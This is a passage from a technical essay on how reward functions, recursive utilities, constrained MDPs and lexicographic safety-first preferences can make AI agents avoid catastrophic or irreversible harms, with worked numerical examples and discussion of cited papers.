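The farmer with the orchard preferred a drought in exactly one of two years, with each year equally likely, to an even chance of drought in both years or neither. A discounted sum gives these gambles the same average score. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the score depends only on the chance of harm in each year, which is one half in both gambles, and not on whether harm in one year changes the chance of harm in the other. Over 100 years, a single coin toss that decides between drought every year and no drought at all gets the same score as a separate toss for each year, although the separate tosses nearly always lead to between 35 and 65 droughts.

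An agent facing a catastrophe should choose between such gambles according to how many harms the world can survive. If two harms together destroy a city but one does not, the agent should prefer exactly one harm, because the city then survives for certain. If a single harm is enough to destroy the city, the agent should prefer the gamble on both or neither, which gives the city an even chance of survival. A general rule against concentrated harms would get this second, arguably more important case wrong. A discounted sum can get both cases right if the state records how much damage the city has suffered.

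The hard case is when harms don't interact. Suppose two accidents would each kill a different 100 people. The choice is between 100 deaths for certain and an even chance of 200 or none. Indifference seems reasonable, because the expected number of deaths is the same. But some people would accept the 100 deaths to rule out 200, while others would gamble for the chance that nobody dies. A designer who agrees with the first group wants the agent to be risk-averse about the total harm, even though the state already records everything relevant.

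### Risk aversion about the total

The usual way to express risk aversion is to apply a concave function f, one that flattens out as its input grows, to the discounted total G. The agent then maximises the average of f(G) instead of the average of G. For example, with f(G) = −e^(−G) and γ = 0.9, the agent might face two possible harms of 1, one now and one a step later. An even chance of both or neither scores −½(e^1.9 + 1) = −3.84, and an even chance of one or the other scores −½(e¹ + e^0.9) = −2.59, so the agent prefers exactly one harm.

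A designer might hope to get the same effect by choosing a different reward for each state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all histories in the same order, their totals satisfy

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some number a and some positive b. A new reward with the same ranking can therefore only rescale the old total and shift it by a constant. The usual risk-averse functions (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic) all bend the total, so none of them is available.

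Here is a short version of the argument:

1. Let i be the state-action pair with the highest reward, j the one with the lowest and k any other. The reward for k lies some fraction λ of the way from j's reward to i's.
2. Some history made up only of i and j gives i a share λ of the total discounted weight. This is where γ has to be at least 0.5. At γ = 0.4, the first step alone carries 60% of the weight, so i can't have a share between 40% and 60%.
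3. Under the first reward, this history ties with repeating k forever. The second reward ranks histories in the same order, so they tie under it too.
4. The second reward for k is therefore also a fraction λ of the way from j's to i's. This holds for every k, so the second reward is a rescaled and shifted version of the first.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary. Some lower limit on γ is necessary, because at γ = 0.1 the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 rank all histories in the same order as 0, 0.4 and 1. This happens because, with either set of rewards, the first step at which two histories differ determines which ranks higher. Designers rarely use a γ below 0.9, so this hardly matters in practice.

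The two harms show why the theorem holds. Under f, the second harm lowers utility by e^1.9 − e¹ = 3.97 if the first harm has happened, but by only e^0.9 − 1 = 1.46 if it hasn't. A Markov reward can't have different values for the same state and action.

The theorem covers all conceivable histories, including ones that are impossible in a given environment. If the environment branches like a tree, so that the agent can reach each state in only one way, each state determines the whole past, and any transformation of the total is possible. Skalse and Abate don't think this helps much, for the same reason they reject writing a separate reward for each environment in modal tasks.

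As with the landslide, the designer can add the missing information to the state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, cites earlier work that adds the cumulative reward. If the state includes the date and the discounted total so far, the designer can replace each reward with the change it causes in f and stop discounting, because f already applies to a discounted total. The new rewards then add up to f(G), apart from a constant.

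However, this kind of risk aversion fades with time, even in an agent meant to fear catastrophes. Discounting multiplies a loss at step t by γᵗ, so late losses are small, and f is almost a straight line over small amounts. At γ = 0.99, an agent with the exponential f above would give up 5.4 at step 0 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 10. At step 500 it would give up only 0.10, which is the average loss.

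### Risk aversion at every step

A recursive utility can avoid this fading by adjusting for risk at every step, before discounting. In the notation of the Bellman equation, the form that Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, uses is

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · φ⁻¹(E(φ(V(s′))))

φ expresses the agent's attitude to risk. The agent averages φ(V) over the possible next states, then applies the inverse φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an ordinary value. This value is the *certainty equivalent*, the sure value exactly as good as the gamble. If φ is a straight line, we get the ordinary Bellman equation.

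With φ(x) = −e^(−x), the certainty equivalent of the two-harm gamble is −1.35 when either both harms or neither will occur, and −0.95 when exactly one will, so the agent prefers the second. Stanca shows that, in this family, an agent prefers to spread harms in this way if and only if φ is concave. The agent also has the same attitude to a given risk at step 500 as at step 0.

The agent now cares about when it learns whether a loss will occur. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 10 two steps from now, and the agent can do nothing about it. With the same φ and γ = 0.9, the prospect is worth −6.03 if the agent finds out one step early and −6.24 if it finds out only when the loss would occur. The early news is worth about 0.2 to the agent, even though it can't change what the agent does and so has no quasi-option value.

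Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed the theory for people who care when uncertainty is resolved. They point out that no single utility function over payoffs can represent these preferences, since two prospects can have the same payoffs with the same probabilities but resolve at different times. A person might well pay to end the suspense. But spending resources on useless forecasts seems like a defect in an agent that is supposed to protect other people.

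Preferring early news can also conflict with preferring to spread harms. Stanca compares one coin toss that settles every period with a separate toss for each. The agent learns more about the future from the single toss, but separate tosses make it less likely that every period goes badly. With the two harms above, the single toss has a certainty equivalent of −1.35 and the separate tosses −1.18, so the preference for spreading harms outweighs the preference for early news here.

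### Separate settings for time and risk

The best-known recursive utility comes from a 1989 paper by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Writing c for current consumption and U′ for utility from the next period onwards, we can state it as

U = [(1 − γ)c^ρ + γM^ρ]^(1/ρ), where M = (E(U′^α))^(1/α)

M is the certainty equivalent of the future. The parameter ρ controls how willing the agent is to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another, and a lower α makes it more averse to risk. If α equals ρ, the ranking is the same as under ordinary discounted expected utility, which uses one parameter for both this willingness and risk aversion.

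*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that this matters for climate policy because a planner may be quite willing to shift consumption between generations yet very averse to unlikely disasters. It reports that separating the two attitudes changes the best carbon tax only when the model includes random risk, but that the change can then be large.

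For example, suppose U′ is normally 1 but has a 1% chance of falling to 0.1. With α = 0.5, this risk lowers M by about 1.4%. With α = −4, it lowers M by 68%, even though ρ and γ are unchanged. But if α is negative and the disaster could reduce U′ to 0, any positive probability of disaster makes M equal 0. The agent would then treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of total loss as equivalent to certain loss, which violates continuity.

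Borrowing a value of α from economics is risky too. Stanca finds that the usual values in finance imply that people would pay an unreasonably large share of their wealth to remove persistent risks to consumption growth. Epstein and Zin's formula has only two parameters for three attitudes (to time, risk and early news), so correcting one attitude changes another.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, write that no existing model has all three properties in their title. They discuss Selden and Stux's 1978 alternative, which replaces uncertain consumption in each period with its certainty equivalent and then adds up the discounted utilities.

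| Form | Keeps to its plans | Indifferent to when it learns | Separates time and risk | Can prefer to spread non-interacting harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kreps–Porteus and Epstein–Zin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty equivalent for each period | Not in general | Yes | Yes | No |

The model in the last row seems to suit an agent that shouldn't give up reward for news it can't use, but it doesn't help with concentrated harms. It evaluates each period separately, so it can't distinguish a gamble that causes both harms or neither from one that causes exactly one. Kubler and colleagues show that an agent using this model does keep to its plans in some investment problems, for instance when returns are independent over time and the utility functions have a suitable form. Applying f to the discounted total seems to satisfy all three properties,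 but only if we accept risk aversion that fades with time.

### What recursive utility does to learning

*Dynamic Programming* notes that Epstein–Zin utility has no neat formula as a sum over time, so we have to work with its recursion, which is well behaved. A planner with a model of the environment can therefore still work backwards through the recursion.

Learning from experience is harder because the agent observes only one next state at a time. A standard algorithm moves its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′) after each observation, and these corrections average out to the risk-neutral value. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ to a single V(s′) just gives back V(s′), so the agent would still learn the risk-neutral value. It has to estimate the average of φ(V(s′)) first and then apply φ⁻¹.

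Rare disasters make that average difficult to estimate. With the exponential φ and a 1% chance of losing 10, the disaster contributes more than 99% of the average. An agent that samples 100 next states has a 37% chance of never seeing the disaster and so estimating its risk as zero. Greater aversion to rare harms makes an agent's behaviour depend more on events it has hardly ever observed.

Some progress on this problem is possible. *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the Epstein–Zin recursion into the values that an investment agent learns. But this setting is much easier than one with a single irreversible catastrophe, because financial data contain many ordinary gains and losses to learn from.

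### Letting the past change the attitude

Recursive utility in its usual form still ignores history, so it needs a damage counter just as the discounted sum does. Haskell's version lets both parts of the recursion depend on the past. If h is the history so far, c the current consumption and Ũ the uncertain utility from the next period onwards, then

U = W(h, c, M(h, Ũ))

W combines the present with the future, and M gives the certainty equivalent. For example, an agent could become more averse to risk after a near miss. Haskell derives this form from six axioms and a technical condition on certainty equivalents. One of the axioms is a version of dynamic consistency, so the agent keeps to its plans even though its attitudes change.

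In general, the state has to contain the entire history. With two actions per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps. Haskell shows how to find the smallest memory that is enough. We can merge two histories if they end in the same physical state, if every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other, and if both conditions still hold after any further step. On the hillside, histories with the same number of crossings pass this test, and so do all histories with three or more. Over any fixed number of steps, the histories therefore reduce to the four levels of the damage counter.

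The smallest memory may still be large. If each crossing weakens the soil by an amount that depends on the weather, the agent may have to remember a continuous quantity. Haskell's results cover only problems with a fixed last period. The test also starts from a complete preference over histories and future plans, so a designer must decide how much worse the third crossing is than the second before using the test to find how much the agent must remember.

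## Can harms be handled as constraints?

A designer who can't say how bad a harm is may still be able to say how much of it to allow. Regulators often work this way, setting a maximum level of lead in drinking water without putting a price on lead. A *constrained MDP* gives an agent the same kind of instruction. It has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the agent has to

maximise E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) subject to E(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ δ

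where δ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose a safe policy yields a reward of 1 and never causes harm, while a risky one yields 10 and has a 0.2 chance of causing harm. Any harm is immediate, so discounting plays no part yet. The constraint assigns 1 to harm and 0 to no harm, and the limit is 0.1.

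An agent that has to pick one of the two policies must choose the safe one and earn 1. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its chance of causing harm is exactly 0.1 and its average reward is 5.5. No policy within the limit has a higher average reward.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that forbidding randomisation in a constrained MDP can lower the best achievable value by as much as the gap between the best policy and the worst. A designer might still forbid it, because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a car that randomises its decisions.

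Forbidding randomisation also makes planning harder. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. With randomisation allowed, a planner can check whether any policy meets the limits by solving a set of linear constraints. Without it, the check is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every problem. Szepesvári proves this by showing that such a check could also be used to tell whether a map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town, and the limits require its discounted total to equal the total for returning home every N steps, where N is the number of towns.

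The agent doesn't have to toss coins forever. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how much randomisation occurs in any history. But even a single toss is troubling when the harm is irreversible, because an agent that meets the risk limit on average over both outcomes still runs twice the permitted risk whenever the toss selects the risky policy.

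The best policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. If the agent faces this choice on half of all days and does harmless work on the rest, it can take the risky policy every time, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If it faces the same choice on 80% of days, it can take the risky policy only 62.5% of the time, and if it faces the choice every day, only half the time. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, but Szepesvári gives a two-state constrained example in which no policy that ignores history has this property.

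### Replacing the limit with a price

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price λ on the cost. The *Lagrangian* is

E(total reward) − λ · [E(total cost) − δ]

For any fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. This does not by itself show that the right λ makes the constrained MDP equivalent to a standard one with a penalty in place of the limit.

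Leaving out the constant λδ, the risky policy in the example scores 10 − 0.2λ and the safe one scores 1. The agent always chooses the risky policy if λ is below 45 and never does if λ is above 45. At exactly 45, the coin toss is optimal, but so is choosing the risky policy every time, which exceeds the limit.

Szepesvári uses constrained problems to argue against a narrow reading of the reward hypothesis, on which a single reward is enough for any problem. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. If every non-random policy falls short in the constrained problem, no fixed penalty weight λ can make the right policy the only optimal one. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but any strategy other than random play can be exploited. Similarly, λ must be able to rise if the agent settles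 on the risky policy.

Many algorithms therefore adjust λ while the agent learns. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) treats constrained MDPs as part of a larger class of problems, in which the goal is a convex function of how often a policy visits each state-action pair. It shows that fixed rewards can't express this class, and recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the cost. The agent still learns from a reward at each step, but the reward keeps changing.

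### Only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about any rule that ranks policies using only their expected discounted totals under several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking as the rule does, then so does some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ.

The proof starts from the requirement that two policies with the same k totals tie, which means the k totals determine the single reward's total. All these totals are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the single reward's total must be a weighted sum of the k totals, plus a constant.

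A limit generally can't be expressed as a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate consider a rule that ranks policies that miss a threshold by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by a second reward. They show that no single reward gives this ranking unless the two rewards already rank all policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy exceeds it. A single reward also can't represent a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets if some policies meet one of the thresholds and others miss it.

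The coin toss shows why. Under the limit, the coin toss ranks above the safe policy, which ranks above the risky one. Under any weighted sum, the coin toss scores halfway between the two policies, so it can't rank above both.

A damage counter solved the landslide problem, but adding memory to the state doesn't help here. The limit applies to an average over everything that might happen, which a record of past events doesn't contain. However much the state records, the expected score of an even gamble is halfway between the scores of its two parts.

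### Is a limit a preference?

Like the regulator's 1% limit on spills, this limit violates independence. The safe policy is preferred to the risky one, which breaks the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with the safe one reverses that preference. The safe policy mixed with itself still has an expected reward of 1, while the risky mix has an expected reward of 5.5 and a harm probability of 0.1, which is within the limit.

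An agent that satisfies independence never needs to randomise. If it ranks A at least as high as B, independence preserves that ranking when each is mixed equally with A, so A is at least as good as an even mix of A and B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity. It notes that giving safety strict priority violates only continuity, and that such an agent still has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

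These preferences also violate continuity. The coin toss is better than the safe policy, which is better than the risky one, so continuity requires some gamble between the coin toss and the risky policy to be as good as the safe policy. But any gamble with a chance of the risky policy breaks the limit, so it is worse than the safe policy. Without that chance, the gamble is just the coin toss, which is better than the safe policy. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples. Their conclusion is right, but their continuity example contains a slip. It treats a history as breaking the limit, while their independence example works only if that same history is within the limit.

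Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained MDPs don't refute the reward hypothesis, because objectives that fail the axioms are not goals under their definition. This defends the hypothesis by narrowing what it covers, but a designer who wants to set a limit on harm still can't write that limit as a reward.

A rule imposed on an agent doesn't have to be anybody's preference. Drivers obey speed limits without preferring 50 kilometres an hour to every other speed. A designer whose own preferences satisfy all the axioms might still impose a limit, perhaps because the law requires one or because the agent's estimates of reward are unreliable. If the agent mistakenly estimates that the risky policy yields a reward of 1,000, a penalty of 100 per harm no longer deters it, since 1,000 − 0.2 × 100 = 980. An agent with a limit still takes the risky policy only half the time. The limit doesn't protect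 against errors in the harm probability, however.

However, a designer who can assign a penalty H to the harm does not need the coin toss. The risky policy is then worth 10 − 0.2H, the safe one is worth 1, and the coin toss is worth the average of the two. Unless H is exactly 45, one of the two policies is better than the coin toss. So limits are most useful when nobody can give H a value, or when the designer is accountable to somebody else.

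### An allowance that depends on what might have happened

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that constraints can also make an agent inconsistent over time. The only optimal policy for a constrained MDP can violate Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses Haviv's example, which limits the long-run share of time an agent can expect to spend in bad states. Suppose the limit is 12%. The agent enters one of two regions with equal probability. In the first, it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. In the second, it can choose action a, which keeps it out of bad states, or action b, which earns more reward but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. If it plans to choose b, its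 expected share of time in bad states is 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is over the limit, so it plans to choose a.

When the agent reaches the second region and plans again from there, b counts only 0.1 against the limit, so it is allowed. But if the agent switches to b, it breaks the limit as judged from the start. A naive agent with hyperbolic discounting makes the same mistake, but here the discount curve is not the cause.

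Chong and colleagues argue that the original plan is still optimal, but under a modified limit. The first region contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected cost, which leaves 0.02 for the second. Since the agent reaches the second region only half the time, it may spend up to 4% of its time there in bad states. If the state includes this allowance, the agent keeps to its plan. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) solves Haviv's example with a similar quantity, which it calls the "risk-to-go".

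Whether an agent in the second region should give up reward because of damage it might have caused in the first depends on what the limit covers. If it covers a fleet of 1,000 robots, about half of which end up in each region, the sacrifice makes sense because the robots in the first region actually use up most of the allowance. For a single robot, the sacrifice seems odd, since the first region no longer matters.

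Haviv points out that the problem disappears if the limit applies to each history separately instead of to the average. But such a limit can be impossible to meet. In the example, an agent that ends up in the first region breaks the limit whatever it does.

Haviv's example needs separate regions that the agent can't leave, and irreversible harms create such regions. They also make it dangerous to renew an agent's risk allowance with each task. If an agent is allowed a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm in each of ten tasks, and uses the full allowance each time, it has about a 65% chance of causing the harm at least once.

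### What a discounted limit allows

Constrained MDPs usually discount costs as well as rewards, which brings back the problem of late harms. Suppose the cost of a harm is 1, γ is 0.99 and the limit is 0.01. For an immediate harm, this limit permits a probability of at most 1%. But a harm that is certain to happen at step d has a discounted cost of 0.99ᵈ, which is within the limit as soon as

d ≥ ln 100 / ln(1/0.99) = 458.2

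The limit therefore permits the agent to cause a harm that is sure to happen from step 459 on. If the harm has only a 50% chance of happening, the limit permits it from step 390. If the harm is sure to happen and permanent, so that it counts as 1 at every step, the limit permits it from step 917.

A limit can be worse than a penalty in this respect, because a penalty gives a late harm a little weight, whereas a harm that keeps the total within the limit has none. The agent may also comply by postponing a harm instead of preventing it. For example, a harm that is certain to occur at step 400 has a discounted cost of 0.018, which breaks the limit, but the agent can satisfy the limit by delaying the harm 59 steps.

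The designer can discount costs more slowly than rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999 for costs, the limit permits a harm that is guaranteed to occur only if it occurs at step 4,603 or later. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) covers models in which the objective and each limit have their own discount factors, and proves that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets all the limits. Checking whether any policy meets them all can be difficult. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's result that this check is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 limits that all have different discount factors.

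### Limits on ever causing harm

A designer could instead limit the probability that the agent *ever* causes the harm, or require that it never does. Some recent methods use the probability that no harm happens before a random stopping time. The table compares these limits for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, with a 1% chance of stopping after each step.

| Limit | Certain harm at step 1,000 | 0.5% chance of harm now | One-in-a-million chance of harm at every step, forever |
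|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost of the first harm at most 0.01 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Probability of ever causing harm at most 0.01 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No possibility of harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Chance of no harm before the random end at least 0.99 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A limit on the probability of ever causing harm treats harm at all dates alike. To write it as a constrained MDP, the designer adds a flag to the state that records whether the harm has happened and assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 when the flag first changes. The main difficulty is that an agent that runs forever with the same small risk at each step will eventually cause the harm, so it can't meet the limit. Over a million steps, a 1% limit allows a risk of about one in 100 million per step. After the first harm, the limit gives the agent no reason to avoid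 further harms, because they don't change whether it has ever caused one. Because the limit applies to an average over histories, it also violates independence and can make the agent inconsistent, as in Haviv's example.

Requiring certainty rules out choosing at random between a safe policy and a risky one, because any chance of choosing the risky one breaks the rule. But certainty is much harder to achieve. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to stay within its limits at every step from every permitted starting point. They start with a small region where a simple controller can keep the robot safe forever, then train a backup policy to return the robot there without breaking a limit on the way. Whenever the main policy proposes an action, a final layer replaces it with the nearest action that still lets the backup policy bring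 the robot back in time. This resembles the earlier instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state.

Discounting doesn't weaken the guarantee in this method, because the guarantee comes from the final layer, which doesn't discount anything. The discount applies while the backup policy is learning. The policy scores βᴺ if it gets the robot back safely in N steps, where β is a discount factor below 1, and 0 if the robot breaks a limit first. A failure scores 0 whether it comes early or late, so the discount only favours faster returns.

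In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a loop whose top was above a three-metre ceiling. With this method, the drone stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 flights. When Yun and colleagues removed the final layer after training, it didn't stay below the ceiling in any flight. A common method that adjusts λ during training kept only 59% of flights below the ceiling. A large fixed penalty kept 99.9% below it, but the drone followed the path about half as accurately as with the new method. This is good evidence that training an agent with a limit doesn't ensure that it obeys the limit afterwards. However, the new method's guarantee assumes that the designer knows exactly how each action changes the state and that chance plays no part. That assumption may be realistic for the drone, but hardly for an agent whose waste might reach a well in twenty years.

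Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, deal with agents that have to work out which of several tasks they face. They object to limits on expected cost because these let an agent behave unsafely in particular states as long as the average is low enough. Instead, they use a *safety value*, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. The agent's beliefs about its task are part of the state, because the same action may be safe in one task and unsafe in another. In a safe state, the safety value V under a policy satisfies

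V(s) = E(V(s′))

and in an unsafe state it is 0.

This equation doesn't determine V by itself. If the agent can stay in one safe state forever, the equation for that state is just V = V, which is true of any number, so a learning algorithm could settle on the wrong one. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · E(V(s′))

For the agent that stays in one safe state, this gives V = 1, as it should. The discounted value is the probability that no harm occurs before the random end. For any fixed policy, it approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

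But at any fixed γ below 1, a harm still counts for less the later it occurs. A harm certain to happen in d steps gives a safety value of 1 − γᵈ. The agent must keep this value at or above 1 − δ, so with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the rule again permits a certain harm 459 or more steps away. This rule is equivalent to a limit of δ on the discounted cost of the first harm, which is why the first and last rows of the table agree.

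Li and colleagues check the limit at every step instead of only at the start. If the proposed action's safety value is too low, a second policy trained only for safety takes over. An agent heading for a harm 1,000 steps away therefore passes the check at first but fails it once the harm is fewer than 459 steps away. The discount has done no damage if the agent can still avoid the harm at that point, but the check comes too late if the agent took an irreversible shortcut at the start.

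In the tests, a simulated running robot had to stay below a speed limit. Violations fell almost to zero, while a method that limits expected cost reduced them much less. The tests included only three training runs per environment, and speeding is an easy case for a discounted safety value because the violation is immediate and the robot can slow down again. For delayed harms, a designer who knows the longest possible delay D can choose a γ above δ^(1/D), so that a harm that is sure to happen fails the check even at that delay. With δ = 0.01 and a delay of 10,000 steps, γ must be above about 0.99954.

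## Can avoiding harm come strictly first?

An agent that obeys a limit on harm has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. A designer might instead want the agent to be as safe as possible and to consider reward only when choosing between equally safe plans. This ordering is *lexicographic*, like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same.

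A lexicographic preference can satisfy every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom except continuity. By Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which Shakerinava and colleagues restate, a preference satisfies the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) if and only if we can rank lotteries as follows. We give each outcome a vector, or list of numbers, and average each entry over a lottery's outcomes, weighted by probability. We then compare the two lotteries' averages in order, and the first that differs decides the ranking. The vectors need only finitely many entries if there are finitely many outcomes. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, and that entry is an ordinary utility.

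For example, suppose a town ranks plans first by fewest expected deaths and then by most money. A plan with 0.01 expected deaths and a profit of 500 has the vector (−0.01, 500), which ranks above (−0.02, 1,000,000). We could subtract 10 million from the money entry for every expected death without changing any ranking, because money matters only when expected deaths are equal. So this ranking does not set an exchange rate between deaths and money.

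### One outcome worse than everything else

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries a preference needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are enough. They single out a disaster, written o†, and assume an axiom they call *Safety First*. For any lotteries p and q that can't lead to the disaster, and any ε above 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

Any chance of disaster therefore makes even the best safe lottery worse than the worst safe one. If p and q are safe lotteries and p is better than q, a gamble between p and the disaster o† is better than q when the chance of disaster is 0 and worse than q at every chance above 0. The gamble is never exactly as good as q, which violates continuity.

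If the safe lotteries satisfy all four axioms among themselves, a plan that avoids disaster with probability α has the utility

(α − 1, α · average utility if no disaster happens)

A plan with a 20% chance of disaster and an average reward of 50 otherwise has a utility of (−0.2, 40).

To extend this to sequences, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, so that a common past never changes the order of two futures. If an ordinary step has reward r and the utility of what follows is (u₁, u₂), the utility of the whole is

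(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂)

Here 1 + u₁ is the chance that the future stays safe. If a step gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9 and the plan above comes next, the utility is (−0.2, 0.8 × 10 + 0.9 × 40) = (−0.2, 44). The reward counts only if no disaster follows, because a history that ends in disaster has utility (−1, 0) whatever happened earlier.

This approach has consequences a designer may not want. If poisoning one well and poisoning a hundred are both disasters, they score the same. Nothing that happens after a disaster counts either, so the agent has no reason to limit the damage. The designer could add another entry to separate large disasters from small ones, but then a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large disaster would outweigh the certainty of a small one.

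Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the two entries with an agent that has four steps to collect rewards and faces a 10% chance of disaster each time it leaves a risky state. In one risky state, the agent goes left even though the rewards are higher on the right, because going right is less safe. For example, if the route on the right passes through one more risky state, the chance of safety falls from 90% to 81%, and no reward can compensate for that drop. In another risky state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right, where it earns more. The agent needs two numbers for each option to make these decisions, the chance of safety and the expected reward.

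Unlike a constrained agent, a lexicographic agent never needs to choose actions at random, and one policy is best for it from every starting state. To find that policy, a planner can keep only the actions in each state that give the best chance of safety. Every policy that uses only these actions is equally safe, so the planner can then maximize reward as in an ordinary MDP.

### Should the agent discount disasters?

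The proof that a lexicographic agent always has such a policy has a gap. Shakerinava and colleagues assume that every entry has a discount factor below 1, but their recursion doesn't discount u₁, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the preference that the Safety First axiom describes.

The axioms require the recursion to leave the safety entry undiscounted. Every history has a safety entry of either 0 or −1. If an uneventful day multiplied this entry by 0.99, a disaster tomorrow would have an entry of −0.99, which no history in the model has. A disaster tomorrow must therefore be exactly as bad as one today.

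Temporal γ-indifference, the axiom about delay that gives a constant discount factor, also conflicts with Safety First if it applies to disasters. At γ = 0.99, the agent would have to be indifferent between a 49.7% and a 50.3% chance of disaster, which Safety First rules out. Shakerinava and colleagues apply the axiom only to safe outcomes, which gives a constant γ for rewards.

In a finite environment, the result about optimal policies still holds without discounting the safety entry. Let V be the best achievable chance of never having a disaster from a given state. Suppose the agent always picks an action that keeps the average V of the next state equal to the current V. The average V then stays at its starting value after any number of steps. Since V is 0 after a disaster and never above 1, the chance that no disaster has happened yet is always at least the starting V, so the agent achieves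 the best possible chance of never having a disaster. The reward entry can keep its own γ below 1.

Without a discount, the equation for V can have several solutions, as can the equation for Li and colleagues' safety value. The planner can find the right one by first assuming that every state except the disaster is perfectly safe, then lowering its estimates step by step.

A more serious problem arises when the agent runs forever and every action carries some risk. Every policy then ends in disaster and scores (−1, 0), so the agent is indifferent between a one-in-a-billion risk per step and causing the disaster today. An undiscounted safety entry therefore suits tasks that end, or environments where the agent can eventually become completely safe.

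Discounting the safety entry gives the agent a reason to postpone a disaster, but it also makes the agent far too willing to accept a late one. At γ = 0.99, a certain disaster at step 1,000 has a safety entry of −0.000043, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster now has −0.0001. The agent therefore accepts the certain disaster to avoid the small immediate risk, and it would do the same for any certain disaster at least 917 steps away. Because safety comes strictly first, no reward can change this choice. A larger penalty can't change it either, because multiplying the safety entry by a million leaves every comparison the same.

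### A very large penalty instead

If the designer only needs the right optimal policy in one finite environment, an ordinary reward with a large penalty for disaster is enough. Consider the policies that fix one action for each state. Suppose that any two of them differ by at most 100 in expected total reward, and that their chances of disaster are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. With a penalty of K, the riskier policy's expected penalty is at least 0.001K larger, while its expected reward is at most 100 higher. Any K above 100,000 therefore ranks the safer policy first. Equally safe policies have the same expected penalty, so they are ranked by expected reward.

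Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a similar threshold for tasks that end and have no discounting. Their penalty is

(highest reward − lowest reward) · D / C

where D is the largest average number of steps that any policy takes to finish, and C is the smallest difference between two policies' chances of ending safely. If rewards differ by up to 1 per step, D is 100 and C is 0.001, this again gives 100,000. The formula breaks down when two policies are equally safe, because C is then 0, so it is better to take the smallest difference that isn't 0. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task. That can't be right, because an agent whose most rewarding route is already the safest one needs no penalty.

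The threshold changes with the environment. If the agent moves to a place where the chances of disaster differ between actions by as little as 0.00001, a penalty of 100,000 lowers the expected utility of the riskier action by only 1. The agent will take that extra risk for a reward of 2, and the designer would need a penalty of 10 million to be sure of preventing this.

Discounting raises the threshold further when disasters are delayed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that pays a penalty at every step after it enters an unsafe state, which it can never leave. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, the penalty per step has to exceed

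(highest reward − lowest reward)/γᴴ − highest reward

As in the shortcut example, dividing by γᴴ makes the required penalty grow quickly with the delay.

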